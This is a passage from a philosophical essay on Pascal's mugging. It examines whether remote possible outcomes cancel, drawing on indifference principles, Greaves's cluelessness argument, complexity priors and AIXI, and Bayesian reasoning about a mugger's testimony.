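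Spreading credence evenly along the spectrum does not help either, because the spectrum can be measured by wavelength or by frequency. The bands from 400 to 500 nanometres and from 600 to 700 nanometres are equally wide in wavelength, so an agent who is indifferent over wavelengths gives them the same credence. In frequency, the first band runs from 600 to 750 terahertz and the second from 430 to 500 terahertz. The first is more than twice as wide, so an agent who is indifferent over frequencies gives it more than twice the credence. An agent has no reason to prefer either scale.

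In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) also objects that indifference principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty. Someone who knows that a coin is fair faces a known risk, while someone who knows nothing about the coin faces uncertainty, but the principle of indifference gives both a credence of one half in heads.

### Exact counterparts

Greaves accepts that the principle is false if it applies to every partition and we are generous about what counts as evidential symmetry, but she does not think we should give up all reasoning of this kind. Doctors and statisticians often start with a "flat" prior, which favours no hypothesis, and revise it as results come in. Without any such assumptions, a patient would have no grounds for believing what her doctor says about a test result. Greaves adds that nearly every true principle is a special case of some false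 one, so the failure of the general principle proves little about its restricted versions. She concedes that nobody yet knows how to state the right restriction. Roger White suspects that the mistake is instead calling claims evidentially symmetric too readily. Greaves thinks this would change little here, since we would still have to say which cases qualify.

Greaves thinks we can recognise some of them anyway. Each of the countless stories in which helping the old lady leads to an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century has an exact and equally plausible counterpart in which *not* helping her does. In slides for a talk on the subject, Greaves states the condition in terms of reasons. Any reason to favour the hypothesis that the first act brings E₁ and the second brings E₂ has an analogue that favours the reverse hypothesis in precisely the same way.

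This restriction avoids the problem with the book, where the credence in red changed because we could divide "not red" into black, blue and other colours while leaving "red" whole. When we divide one of two exact counterparts, we can always divide the other in the same way. For example, if we split the story about helping into a version where the delay makes someone miss a bus and a version where it makes someone catch one, we can likewise split the story about walking on. However finely we divide them, both sides have the same number of versions, so the credences stay equal.

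Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, defines this kind of symmetry precisely. Two descriptions of the same possibilities are symmetric if relabelling can turn either into the other and applying the same relabelling twice restores the original. Any feature that might be a reason for belief under one description then has a match under the other, so a difference in belief would be arbitrary. Greaves's stories pass this test if the agent knows nothing relevant that distinguishes helping from walking on.

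Norton, however, accepts indifference but argues that probabilities cannot represent complete ignorance. His main example is a glass of wine and water in which neither liquid is more than twice as plentiful as the other. If we spread our credence evenly over the ratio of water to wine, which lies between 1/2 and 2, the chance that there is more wine than water is one third. If we spread it evenly over the ratio of wine to water, the chance is two thirds. Yet the two descriptions are symmetric, since each becomes the other when we swap "wine" and "water". In Norton's alternative, an ignorant agent gives the same degree of support to every claim that could be either true or false. With two coins, for example, "one head" gets no more support than "heads on the first coin and tails on the second", although it covers more cases.

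This is a serious threat to cancellation, because an agent without numerical probabilities has no p and q to subtract. But the wine example doesn't rule out what Greaves needs, which is only equal credence in two exact counterparts. The contradiction comes from spreading credence evenly over a range. If we require only that swapping "wine" and "water" leaves our credences unchanged, then "more wine" and "more water" each get one half, and Norton himself finds probability distributions that satisfy this requirement. This doesn't answer Norton completely, because he also argues that even simple problems can have several competing symmetries that require incompatible probabilities, so a perfect swap does not always make it safe to assign probabilities.

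Other critics of Lenman respond without trying to find the right restriction on the principle of indifference. Mason, in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), concedes that nobody can defend the principle independently, but argues that practical reasoning requires it, so abandoning it would mean abandoning rationality as a whole. Chappell thinks the sceptic has the burden of proof. On this view, saving a child has a visible value of one life, and if we know nothing about the long-term effects, we have no reason to revise that value up or down.

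In a post that shares Lenman's title, *consequentialism and cluelessness*, Chappell points out that his own reply is weaker than Greaves's. He says an agent may defensibly leave the value at one life, while Greaves thinks rationality plausibly requires it. This difference matters a great deal in the mugging. If equal credences are only permissible, someone whose credences lean very slightly towards the mugger's story may not be making a mistake, and they should pay if enough lives are at stake.

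Lenman also objects that knowing an act makes no difference is quite unlike having no idea whether its effects will be wonderful or terrible, so it makes no sense to treat the two cases alike. Chappell agrees that the cases differ, but thinks the difference belongs in the agent's attitudes. The agent should feel far more anguish when she is ignorant of the effects, and wish much more strongly for information. At the magic lever, for instance, she should be desperate for a clue, but if none is available, she may as well save the five dollars.

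### Unlikely effects that still count

Greaves concludes that an act's expected value depends entirely on its foreseeable effects. She explains in a footnote that, in this context, "foreseeable" has a wider meaning than usual and covers any effect that we have clear overall reason to think more likely after one act than after another, even if it is extremely unlikely after both. The deaths of 3^^^^3 people would therefore count as a foreseeable effect of keeping five dollars if we had clear overall reason to think them more likely after keeping the money than after handing it over, although nobody would ordinarily call them foreseeable.

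A remote possibility cancels out only if the agent has no reason to think that one choice makes it more likely than another. The disaster that might follow from typing QWERTYUIOP cancels out because nothing suggests that typing the letters makes it more likely than not typing them. The mugger's threat does not cancel out if paying him makes the threatened deaths even slightly less likely and the agent has clear reason to think so. The deaths then count as foreseeable and outweigh the five dollars.

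If Greaves's argument succeeds, exact counterparts add nothing to the comparison, whatever the finite stake, but the argument does not show that the mugger's story and its mirror are exact counterparts. In the old lady case, swapping "help" and "walk on" leaves everything the agent knows about future dictators unchanged. In the mugging, the mugger threatened to kill if the agent refuses, and swapping "pay" and "refuse" turns this into a threat to kill if she pays, which nobody has made. Anyone who uses the argument against the mugger must show that this difference in the evidence does not favour paying.

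Greaves also excludes decisions with substantial reasons on each side that are hard to weigh against one another. She thinks no plausible principle of indifference applies to these decisions.

### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan try to restore the symmetry by explaining what the mugger changes. They call a possibility *decision-theoretically salient* for an agent once she has included it in her calculation, even if only as one of a large group. The mugger has made salient to Pascal only the remote rewards for paying. In Hiller and Hasan's continuation of Bostrom's dialogue, several of the mugger's associates have joined him in the alley, and a Mysterious Stranger asks how anyone can be sure that their aims don't conflict with his. The Stranger then asks the mugger for the lowest reasonable probability that something wonderful will happen to Pascal if he declines. The mugger, who had earlier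 pressed Pascal for the same kind of estimate about his own offer, has no good answer.

Pascal first suggests that every story that breaks the known laws of nature might be equally unlikely. The mugger points out that this cannot be right, because some of these stories combine several others, and a combination is less likely than its parts. The Stranger agrees with the mugger and makes a more careful proposal, that for each remote outcome of one choice, the other choice has a remote outcome with the same probability and the same reward. The two outcomes need not be alike in any other way.

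His example is a wallet that grows wings. If Pascal hands it over, the mugger might take it home, where it might fly into the mugger's sink. Paying makes this strange event more likely. But if Pascal keeps the wallet, it might fly into his own sink, and as far as anyone can tell this is just as likely.

The mugger objects that his sink is probably bigger. The objection is silly, but it exposes a weakness in matching outcomes by their probability and value. Hiller and Hasan's pairs involve different events, and any difference between the events could be a reason to think one of them more likely. Greaves's counterparts avoid this problem because they describe the same effect after opposite acts. The Stranger grants that the mugger may be right about the sinks, but says that the total expected value of the unlikely outcomes on one side equals the total on the other. A mismatch in one pair then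 doesn't matter if the rest of the set makes up for it. He allows that some of these outcomes may be objectively more likely than others, but he thinks Pascal has no reason to assign the greater total to either side.

The equality has to come from Pascal's lack of any reason to favour either total, not from the number of possibilities. If he estimated every probability separately and his small mismatches were independent of one another, their sum would behave like Greaves's random walk and tend to drift further from zero as he added pairs. Hiller and Hasan also need more than Pascal thinking each side equally likely to have the greater total. If the paying side would then be ahead by 100 and the refusing side by only 10, he should still expect paying to come out ahead by 45. The totals cancel only if he also has no reason to expect a larger margin on one side than on the other. With infinitely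 many possibilities, whether they cancel also depends on how he pairs them and adds them up.

The reply is more convincing when a possibility stands out only because someone has thought of it. The mugger claims that anyone can imagine that the next person they talk to is secretly him, and should give that person their wallet in the hope of a reward. Pascal answers that it is just as possible that they will keep their wallet and still get the reward. Thinking of one of these possibilities does not make it more likely than the other.

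But a real mugger also gives his word, as Hiller and Hasan's mugger objects. If his word makes the reward for paying even slightly more likely than its counterparts, he has done more than draw attention to that reward. Hiller and Hasan therefore also argue that his testimony should not raise Pascal's credence, partly because someone with such powers would have little need for a wallet. The many-muggers reply depends on this argument about testimony, because Hiller and Hasan concede that Pascal should perhaps pay if the totals are unequal.

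### Ordinary small risks

Dismissing the mugger's story because it is unlikely would also threaten ordinary caution, since many sensible precautions guard against unlikely events. Hiller and Hasan avoid this problem because they never ignore a possibility simply for being improbable. In their example, Pascal thinks that driving his car has a slight chance of making the world worse through its greenhouse gases and a smaller chance of making it better. No equally likely benefit offsets the harm, so he takes it into account and avoids frivolous drives. He still drives to work because he hopes that the benefits outweigh the expected harm.

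Pascal reasonably worries that the mugger is about to knock him out and steal his wallet. But we can divide that worry into the possibilities that the blow will land 10 seconds and one quadrillionth of a second from now, 10 seconds and two quadrillionths from now, and so on. Each is extremely unlikely, perhaps even less likely than the mugger's promised reward. The mugger asks why Pascal may ignore the reward but not these possibilities.

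The Stranger answers that being hit at any given moment is less likely if Pascal moves away. Suppose that Pascal's chance of being hit during a certain second is 1 in 100 if he stays and 1 in 1,000 if he steps back. Divided evenly among a quadrillion moments, the chance for each is 10⁻¹⁷ if he stays and 10⁻¹⁸ if he steps back. Stepping back therefore lowers the chance by 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ at every moment, which adds up to 0.009 over the whole second. Pascal can count all these tiny possibilities and still reach the ordinary conclusion that he should step back. In the dialogue, he puts his wallet away and takes several quick steps back.

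The same test applies to Balfour's argument that expected utility theory would have us make even our most minor decisions for the sake of humanity's long-term wellbeing, because each might slightly affect an enormous number of future people. Hiller and Hasan say their reply answers this argument only where a risk to future people has an equally likely and equally weighty counterpart. They think at least some of Balfour's risks have one, but they do not claim that the reply justifies ignoring the distant future in general.

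### Unlikely deities

In *1% Skepticism*, Schwitzgebel makes a similar argument about deities who have announced nothing. He has a credence of roughly 1 per cent that some radically sceptical scenario is true, for instance that he is dreaming or living in a small simulation. He describes being undecided one afternoon between weeding his garden and reading Borges. Someone who takes sceptical scenarios seriously might also have a credence of 1 in 10⁵⁰ in a being who will give him 10⁵⁰ lifetimes' worth of pleasure if he weeds. Should this possibility decide what he does?

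He thinks not, for three reasons. The first is symmetry. He can imagine deities who reward whatever others punish, and he does not expect unlikely deities, as a group, to treat him better for weeding than for reading. The second is that so many lifetimes of pleasure may not be proportionately more valuable than one, and the third is that he is averse to losses. He does not claim that symmetry always holds. He accepts that if a deity offered him 10⁵⁰ lifetimes of pleasure for giving up chocolate, and no other deity or consideration weighed against the offer, it might be rational for someone neutral about risk to give up chocolate for ever.

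Schwitzgebel describes his credences as "approximately symmetrical and canceling", but approximate symmetry would not be enough. A 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of 10⁵⁰ lifetimes' worth of pleasure has an expected value of one lifetime. Suppose that a lifetime is 80 years, that weeding instead of reading would deprive him of three hours of ordinary pleasure, and that value is proportional to time. For reading to be the better choice, the opposite possibilities would have to match to within about one part in 230,000, and imagining complementary deities does not make anyone's credences that precise.

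He sets his credences in another way. He says that his indifference between particular deities partly reflects a general sense that such remote possibilities do not greatly change the expected value of his actions, and he sees no reason not to let that sense guide him. He is therefore adjusting his credences to fit a judgement about expected value that he already holds. That may be reasonable for someone who is more confident that he can read Borges in peace than he is about the probability of any deity. But it does not help an agent who must work out her credences first and then act on the expected value they produce.

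## The case that a remainder survives and decides the matter

Yudkowsky's argument against cancellation concerns an agent who works out her credences before acting on them. His example is an AI that estimates how complicated each possibility is, derives a probability from that and multiplies it by the stake. In the thread under *Pascal's Mugging*, the commenter who sided with McCabe about QWERTYUIOP wrote that the priors for the letters saving the world and destroying it are "as far as we know, exactly the same". Yudkowsky objected that these are different scenarios and asked whether anyone could rely on the two probabilities matching if an AI calculated them "without desiring that they come out exactly equal".

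He thinks the opposite possibilities do not cancel exactly, and with a stake of 3^^^^3, any gap between their probabilities is enough to decide the matter. A googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If the probabilities differed by only 2 to the power of minus a googolplex, multiplying that difference by 3^^^^3 would still give, for practical purposes, 3^^^^3. Even if the AI were almost certain that the mugger was a philosopher playing a joke, that would not affect what it did.

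A critic whom Yudkowsky addresses as Andrew complained that Yudkowsky was making up all the numbers, and that anyone who can imagine a stake of 3^^^^3 can just as well imagine a probability of 1/3^^^^3. Yudkowsky replied that an agent can't pick whatever probability she likes, because it has to come from a procedure she can carry out. Another commenter asked how a calculation could produce any difference when the AI has no data connecting a few typed letters with distant lives. But an agent needs some probabilities before she has any data, and the procedure that supplies them may already favour one side.

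### Bostrom's hunches

In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom makes a similar argument about human credences. Under the extended decision rule, the slightest change in the chance of an infinite good outweighs every finite consideration. Bostrom argues that opposite possibilities would cancel under this rule only if their probabilities matched perfectly, "down to the nineteenth decimal place and beyond". He is answering a defender of the rule who might say that it is harmless in practice, because for every bizarre scenario in which genocide brings about an infinite good, there is an equally probable one in which it brings about an infinite bad.

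People's credences are not that orderly. They respond to how simple a hypothesis seems, fanciful analogies with experience, what authorities have said, and hunches. Bostrom thinks it would be almost miraculous if credences formed this way always balanced without remainder. If they don't, the appeal to cancellation makes matters worse. The agent must still make an enormous sacrifice under the rule, but now because of a slight hunch. Hunches also change, so she might have to give a stranger everything on Monday and nothing on Tuesday, despite learning nothing in between.

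Finite stakes leave some room for error, but in the earlier example with a stake of 10³⁰, a hunch that lowered q by a billionth would make the agent pay.

### The complexity prior

The procedure Yudkowsky has in mind is the complexity prior, which gives simpler hypotheses more probability. It treats a hypothesis as a computer program that generates what the agent observes. The hypothesis's Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length in bits of the shortest such program, and its prior probability is 2⁻ᴷ. *Algorithmic Information Theory* explains the idea by imagining a program chosen by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A particular ten-bit program turns up with probability 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the chance.

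*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) illustrates this with two short Python programs. One prints zeros forever, and the other prints ten zeros and then ones forever. The second program is longer because it has to count to ten. An agent who has seen ten zeros and measures complexity in Python will therefore expect another zero, although both programs fit what she has seen.

Now suppose that the possibility the mugger describes takes K bits and its mirror takes one bit more. Then

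p = 2⁻ᴷ, q = 2⁻⁽ᴷ⁺¹⁾ = p/2, and p − q = p/2.

If each extra bit needed to describe a possibility halves its probability, and the mirror possibility, in which paying causes an equally large loss, takes one bit more than the mugger's claim, then half of the claim's probability p survives the cancellation. With p at 10⁻²⁰, a stake of 10³⁰ and a cost of 5, the expected value of paying is still about five billion. If the mirror possibility takes ten extra bits, 99.9 per cent of p survives.

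Program lengths are whole numbers, so on this version of the prior the two possibilities either match exactly or differ by at least a factor of two. This counts somewhat against Bostrom, since two whole numbers can easily be equal without any miracle. However, the full version of the prior sums over all the programs that produce the same observations, so small differences are possible again. Suppose the shortest programs on each side are equally long, but the mugger's side has one extra program, 30 bits longer, with no counterpart on the other. It raises p by about one part in a billion. At a stake of 10³⁰, that increase is worth about nine, more than the five the mugger is asking for.

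### Whether the reversed story is as simple

One commenter on the thread argued that the possibilities cancel exactly because the "reversed hypothesis has the same complexity as the original hypothesis". (The commenter added that the evidence for both is the same, which is a separate question about testimony.) The complexity argument has some merit, since a program for a being who watches the agent, reads her choice and then kills 3^^^^3 people needs nearly the same instructions whichever choice triggers the killing.

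But the programs still have to differ somewhere, and how much longer this makes one of them depends on the programming language. In Python, "if not paid" is four characters longer than "if paid", including the space. At eight bits a character, those 32 bits would give the longer version about one four-billionth of the shorter one's probability. If the programmer had instead recorded whether the agent kept the money, the other version would need the "not". In a language whose words for "if" and "unless" were the same length, the two versions would be equally long. These need not be the shortest possible programs, but the difference in length between the shortest ones can also depend on the language.

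The choice of programming language can even guarantee that opposite possibilities get equal weight. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, study a way of scoring agents by the rewards they collect across all well-behaved computable environments, with simple environments counting for more. They take an ordinary programming language and require every program to begin with one of two one-bit keywords, POS, which runs the program as usual, or NEG, which runs it with the sign of every reward reversed. Every environment then has a mirror of the same complexity, and an agent who ignores rewards scores exactly zero, because whatever she gains in one environment she loses in its mirror.

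This result proves exact cancellation, but it doesn't settle the mugging. Alexander and Hutter keep the expected total reward in every environment between −1 and 1, which excludes the mugger's stakes. Their mirror environments also reverse every reward from the start. An agent who has been collecting rewards for years has strong evidence against the mirror of her own world, in which those rewards would have been punishments. To cancel the mugger's threat, she needs a different mirror world, one that matches hers until the mugger appears and then differs only in what happens if she pays. The theorem does not show that this world is as simple as the one he describes.

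### The choice of machine

The formal definition of K uses a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, instead of a programming language. There are infinitely many such machines, and they give different complexities, but the differences are limited. If machine A can run machine B's programs after reading a translator t bits long, no hypothesis has a complexity more than t bits higher on A than on B. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) describes t as small for reasonable machines and for that reason treats complexity as an excellent universal measure.

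The limit is reassuring for prediction. If an agent uses the complexity prior to predict a computable sequence of bits, her mistakes never exceed a constant multiple of the sequence's complexity, so changing the machine raises this maximum by at most a fixed amount.

A fixed number of bits can prevent cancellation, since a single extra bit of complexity halves one probability and leaves the other unchanged. Suppose the translators between machines A and B are each 100 bits long. A hypothesis that is one bit simpler than its mirror on A might be one bit more complicated than its mirror on B, so the agent should pay if she uses A and refuse if she uses B. The same hypothesis is certain to be simpler on both machines only if the gap is more than 200 bits. A hypothesis and its mirror may differ only by a "not", so a gap that large is unlikely.

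Neth describes a common defence of the complexity prior, that agents who start with different machines will come to agree as they see more data. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, sets out the general theorem behind such results. If an agent starts by giving positive weight to every hypothesis on a countable list, and one of them is true, her predictions will almost surely approach the correct probabilities. The theorem therefore gives her no reason to prefer one set of positive starting weights to another. In Yudkowsky's mugging, the agent also has no data to wait for, because she never sees what happens to people outside the simulation.

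In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how much can depend on the machine once an agent has to act as well as predict. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a prior of this kind and chooses whatever maximises its expected reward. They construct two priors that both give every computable environment some probability.

The *indifference prior* is for an agent with a fixed lifetime, who in the simplest case makes one choice, to pay or to refuse. Every program must begin with an extra bit, and if that bit is 1, the machine swaps the two acts. Each hypothesis then has two equally long versions, one as written and one with the effects of paying and refusing swapped. This is the symmetry that the pairing reply needs, and the mugger's threat cancels exactly, but so does every other expected difference between paying and refusing. The agent thinks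 she is as likely to lose her five dollars by keeping them as by handing them over. With a longer lifetime and one extra bit for each choice, Leike and Hutter prove that every way of behaving is equally good for her, whatever she has observed so far.

The *dogmatic prior* has the opposite effect. For any policy that a computer could follow, such as never giving money to strangers, Leike and Hutter give most of the probability to an environment that looks normal while the agent keeps to the policy but never rewards her again once she departs from it. Rewards in their model lie between 0 and 1. They can set the prior so that she is about 99 per cent confident that departing leads to this "hell", which makes departing worth less than 0.01. She then follows the policy for as long as she expects more than 0.01 from it, and following it never gives her evidence that hell isn't there. The same construction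 works for a policy of always paying. The problem can't be detected from the length of the translator, since in this example an ordinary program needs at most seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic machine.

Leike and Hutter needed near-certainty of hell because their rewards are so small. With a stake of 10³⁰, a difference of 10⁻²⁹ between the two probabilities would be enough to outweigh a cost of 5.

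They regard both machines as unnatural but know of no satisfactory test for a natural one. One could require short translators to and from some reference machine, but somebody would still have to choose that machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that AIXI can have no theorem like the one that protects prediction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still accepts this result but adds that making the agent explore can ease the problem. Exploration would not help against Yudkowsky's mugger, since an agent who experimented by refusing could not observe what followed. Alexander and Hutter propose their symmetry as one property that a good machine should have. The proposal is reasonable, but adopting it means deciding in advance that certain possibilities will cancel.

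### When the remainder is negative

Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom gives a general reason to expect a remainder in the mugger's favour. If the mirror possibility is one bit simpler than the original, its probability q is 2p. With p at 10⁻²⁰ and a stake of 10³⁰, paying then has an expected loss of ten billion, plus the five dollars. The agent should refuse, as most people think she should, but she should also be willing to pay a million dollars for the right not to hand over five. At a stake of 3^^^^3, she should be willing to pay any price that anyone could name.

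The problem also arises without a mugger. A commenter called Mitchell pointed out that you can mug yourself by wondering whether something you do determines the fate of 3^^^^3 people. If the program in which typing QWERTYUIOP kills them is one bit shorter than the program in which it saves them, Yudkowsky's AI must never type those letters, and if the killing program is one bit longer, the AI must type them whatever else it has to give up. A remainder would therefore decide even the most trivial acts, as well as how to respond to a mugger.

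Yudkowsky writes that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than give a mugger five dollars because it seemed rational. He concludes from the remainder that something is wrong with an agent who reasons this way, but in 2007 he did not know what.

Bostrom considers the more hopeful view that the remainder is large and favours sensible conduct. Perhaps our descendants will discover physics that lets them create infinitely many people. Ending world hunger seems more likely than genocide to help humanity survive long enough to do this and use the power well. He calls this kind of premise an *empirical stabilizing assumption*. Unlike the cancellation reply, which relies on our having no evidence about remote outcomes, it relies on our having some. But Bostrom warns that anyone unwilling to commit to such an assumption still faces the threat of fanaticism, and he thinks speculation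 about infinite populations is too brittle to be the real reason genocide is wrong.

### Unequal, or impossible to tell apart

The philosopher Shelly Kagan makes the case for cancellation in a passage of *Normative Ethics* (1998) quoted on the web page *symmetry*. He argues that an act always has a very small chance of causing an unforeseen disaster and a corresponding chance of causing something wonderful, and that these chances cancel "if there is indeed no reason to expect either". Yudkowsky asked whether a calculation would make the two probabilities equal. Kagan's condition is about reasons, so it could be met even if the calculated probabilities differed, because such a difference may not be a reason to believe anything.

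If an agent gives the mirror half the probability because her language needs an extra symbol for "not", that one-bit gap reflects her language and is not evidence about the mugger. Another machine, with an equally good claim to be the right one, would reverse the gap. The principle of indifference has the same problem, since it gives different probabilities when applied to wavelength and to frequency. Some of the influences on Bostrom's list, such as an apt analogy or a reliable authority, can be reasons to change one's credences. Gut feelings may explain why people's credences differ, but they do not show that the credences ought to differ.

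But none of this shows that the credences ought to be equal, and the agent often cannot find out what the prior implies. Neth explains that nobody can compute the complexity prior exactly. The agent can look for shorter programs, but she generally cannot prove that she has found the shortest. If the shortest known description of the mugger's story takes 1,000 bits and that of its mirror takes 1,001, somebody may later find a 999-bit description of the mirror. Computable approximations exist, but Neth shows that different approximations do not always converge, even with unlimited data. Yudkowsky's AI uses a "bounded analogue" of the prior, so the approximation may determine the direction of its remainder.

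Perhaps the agent should take her own fallibility into account. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues Bostrom's dialogue by having a friend advise Pascal to do this, since he may be mistaken about his true expected utilities. Suppose the agent knows that the two descriptions differ by one bit but cannot tell which is shorter. For simplicity, let the correct remainder be either 5 × 10⁻²¹, which favours paying the mugger, or −5 × 10⁻²¹. If she thinks these equally likely, her expected remainder is zero and she can keep her money. But if her credence is 0.500001 in the positive value and 0.499999 in the negative one, the expected remainder is 10⁻²⁶, which is worth 10,000 at a stake of 10³⁰. Her doubts make the remainder much smaller, but they remove it only if they balance exactly.

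Failing to calculate that p equals q therefore doesn't prove that they should differ, but it does mean that their equality has to come from a rule about what the agent may believe, which she accepts before calculating. Yudkowsky's argument works against people who expect p and q to come out equal without such a rule, but it doesn't refute Greaves, whose argument for equal credences never relied on a calculation. Greaves's argument stops applying, however, once there is even a weak reason to favour one side.

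## What a promise or threat is evidence for

The most obvious reason to favour one side is that the mugger has said what he will do. Before he speaks, an agent who accepts Greaves's argument thinks this stranger is exactly as likely to reward her for handing over five dollars as to punish her for it. In Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging*, the mugger admits that "Trust me!" is not conclusive evidence, but he thinks it must count at least slightly in favour of what he asserts. Pascal answers that the man's conduct has not inspired confidence. Both could be right, because the mugger asserts two things, that he has magic powers and that he will use them to keep his promise. His speech might make Pascal doubt the powers more than before, but still make him think that a mugger who did have them would be more likely to reward him than to punish him.

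### Bayes's rule

Suppose the stranger promises the agent an enormous reward V for five dollars. Let K be the hypothesis that he has the power to deliver it and keeps his promise. Let R be the hypothesis that he has the power and does the reverse, so that paying brings a loss of V. Let W be the event of his saying what he says. Bayes's rule gives her credence in K once she has heard him:

P(K | W) = P(K) × P(W | K) / P(W).

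P(K) is her credence before he speaks, P(W | K) is the probability that he would say those words if K were true, and P(W) is the probability of her hearing them at all. The rule for R has the same form. P(K | W) is the p of the earlier formula and P(R | W) is q, so dividing one by the other gives

p/q = [P(K)/P(R)] × [P(W | K)/P(W | R)].

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. An agent who starts with equal credences in K and R keeps them equal only if this ratio is exactly one, which means that a being who keeps such promises is just as likely to make them as a being who reverses them.

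Let both priors be 10⁻²⁰, and let the words have a probability of 0.001 overall, so that about one stranger in a thousand would say something of the kind. Nearly all of these strangers are jokers, swindlers or philosophers. Suppose the words have a probability of 0.002 if K is true and 0.001 if R is true. Then

p = 10⁻²⁰ × 0.002/0.001 = 2 × 10⁻²⁰,

q = 10⁻²⁰ × 0.001/0.001 = 10⁻²⁰.

The remainder is 10⁻²⁰. At a stake of 10³⁰, it is worth 10¹⁰, while paying the man costs five. The agent is still almost certain that he is a fraud, but she should pay him unless the likelihood ratio is below about 1.0000000005.

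A commenter under Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* found it very implausible that a threat is no evidence, but suggested that it might be weak enough evidence to remove much of the problem's force. Yudkowsky replied, "Nothing could possibly be that weak." He has a point when 3^^^^3 lives are at stake, because no estimate of how honest muggers are could bring the likelihood ratio close enough to one. So the agent would need an argument that the ratio is exactly one.

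The words determine what to do, though, only if K and R were almost equal beforehand. In the comments on *Alternate approaches to Pascal’s Mugging*, a post on the forum LessWrong, someone asked whether a few easy, familiar statements from him would change the probability that readers already gave to his torturing countless people. Another commenter answered that with 3^^^3 at stake, a change of one in a googolplex would be enough. The first pointed out that so small a change determines what to do only if the opposite probabilities already matched to within one in a googolplex.

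Suppose the agent uses the complexity prior and R is one bit simpler than K in her language, so P(R) is twice P(K). A likelihood ratio of 2 then makes p and q equal, so the mugger's promise creates an exact cancellation that was not there before. If the ratio is 1.5, she should refuse. Testimony is therefore a special threat to arguments like Greaves's, which make the priors exactly equal. For an agent like Yudkowsky's AI, which calculates its priors, the promise only adjusts an imbalance that was probably there already.

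### Why a wizard would want a wallet

Hiller and Hasan use Bayes's rule to support their point that a being with superpowers would have little need for a wallet. Pascal's prior credence in superpowers is very small, and someone with superpowers is much less likely to mug people than someone without them. Pascal's credence in the powers should therefore fall when the mugger claims to have them and asks for money.

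The objection seems right about the powers, although Bostrom's mugger replies that Pascal's money is worth a lot in the Seventh Dimension, where it will help many orphans. But doubting the powers lowers p and q together, and cancellation depends on the difference between them. To test the objection, we can make both likelihoods a thousand times smaller. P(W) stays at about 0.001, because almost everyone who talks like this has no powers. In the table, both priors stay at 10⁻²⁰ and the stake at 10³⁰.

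| P(W given K) | P(W given R) | p | q | Value of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 10¹⁰ |
| 0.000002 | 0.000001 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 10⁻²³ | 10⁷ |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 10⁻²³ | 10⁻²³ | 0 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 10⁻²³ | 2 × 10⁻²³ | −10⁷ |

In the second row, the words are strong evidence against the powers. The agent's total credence in K and R falls by a factor of nearly 700, from 2 × 10⁻²⁰ to 3 × 10⁻²³. Yet the difference between her credences in K and R rises from zero to 10⁻²³, so the offer is worth ten million and she should pay. If the ratio stays at 2, the offer stops being worth five dollars only when both likelihoods are two billion times smaller than in the first row.

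Extra liars do not help much either. Several commenters under Yudkowsky's post worried that an agent known to give in to such threats would attract more of them. More liars would make the words more common, which would raise P(W) and lower p and q by the same factor. But P(W) cannot exceed 1, so even if every stranger the agent met made the same speech, the figure in the first row would fall only from ten billion to ten million.

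Hiller and Hasan's objection works if it also brings the likelihood ratio to one, as in the third row, and it may move the ratio closer. We normally trust an offer partly because we can see what the other person gets out of it. If a being with such powers has no use for five dollars, he must be asking for some other reason. Perhaps he is testing people's generosity and will reward those who pay, or testing their gullibility and will reward those who refuse. Both testers would make the same speech, so hearing it gives us no reason to expect one more than the other. With the smaller likelihoods, however, the match still has to hold to within about five parts in ten million, and it would fail if we had even a slight suspicion that some wizards really do want to trade.

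The objection also works if the mugger's words raise the probability of rewards for refusing by as much as they favour K over R. Hiller and Hasan's Stranger seems to want this too, since he says that, given everything the mugger has said and done, the mugger's story is no likelier than Pascal's getting bliss from keeping his wallet. This is the many-muggers reply again. In the second row, the probability of an equal reward for refusing would have to rise by 10⁻²³ to make up the difference. The point about the wallet explains why the mugger's speech makes his own story only slightly more likely, but not why it should make the others more likely by the same amount.

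### Whether beings like this keep their word

The likelihood ratio depends on how beings with enormous powers behave, and nobody has observed any. The obvious substitute is how people behave, and a commenter under Yudkowsky's post noted that people tend to keep their word. Someone else replied that the mugger claims not to be a person in the usual sense. If this is true, generalisations about people may not apply to him, and if it is false, he has opened the conversation with an outrageous lie for profit and nobody should trust him.

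The second half of the dilemma doesn't matter, because if the mugger has no powers, both K and R are false and nothing enormous happens either way. The first half is more serious. One reply was that the mugger would still be a person in the sense of a thinking being, and that the connection between what thinking beings say and what they do should be weaker in this larger class but still above zero. Another commenter objected that a being who threatens people just to test them behaves nothing like us.

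An agent who can't decide between these views still has trouble justifying a refusal. Suppose she gives 1 per cent credence to the view that human honesty carries over to such beings, which would make the ratio 2, and 99 per cent to the view that it is irrelevant, which would make the ratio 1. Her average ratio is then 1.01, and even with the smaller likelihoods in the table, the remainder is worth 100,000. To refuse, she would need to be almost certain that human honesty is irrelevant, or to balance her suspicion that it carries over with an equal suspicion that such beings tend to do the opposite of what they say.

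People's habits are a less reliable guide to threats than to promises. One commenter noted that people also tend not to kill large numbers of others for no gain, and the mugger gains nothing by killing once the agent has refused and walked away. The reply was that he is still more likely to kill after a refusal than after a payment. A general reluctance to kill makes the deaths less likely whether the agent pays or refuses, but it need not make them equally likely in both cases.

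One writer also found it suspicious that the mugger asked for so little. If he could destroy unseen populations more easily than he could earn five dollars, he would do better to exaggerate his powers ten or a hundred times and ask for six dollars, or ten. That may be so, but in the first row of the table, the offer would still be worth a hundred million even if he had exaggerated a hundredfold.

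Andrew, the critic who had accused Yudkowsky of making up the numbers, preferred a more realistic case in which a man has a bomb in a school. Andrew would defer to the police on how to calm him down. The decision depends on whether giving the man five dollars would make him more or less likely to set the fuse, and Andrew thought it wrong to assume in advance that paying could only help.

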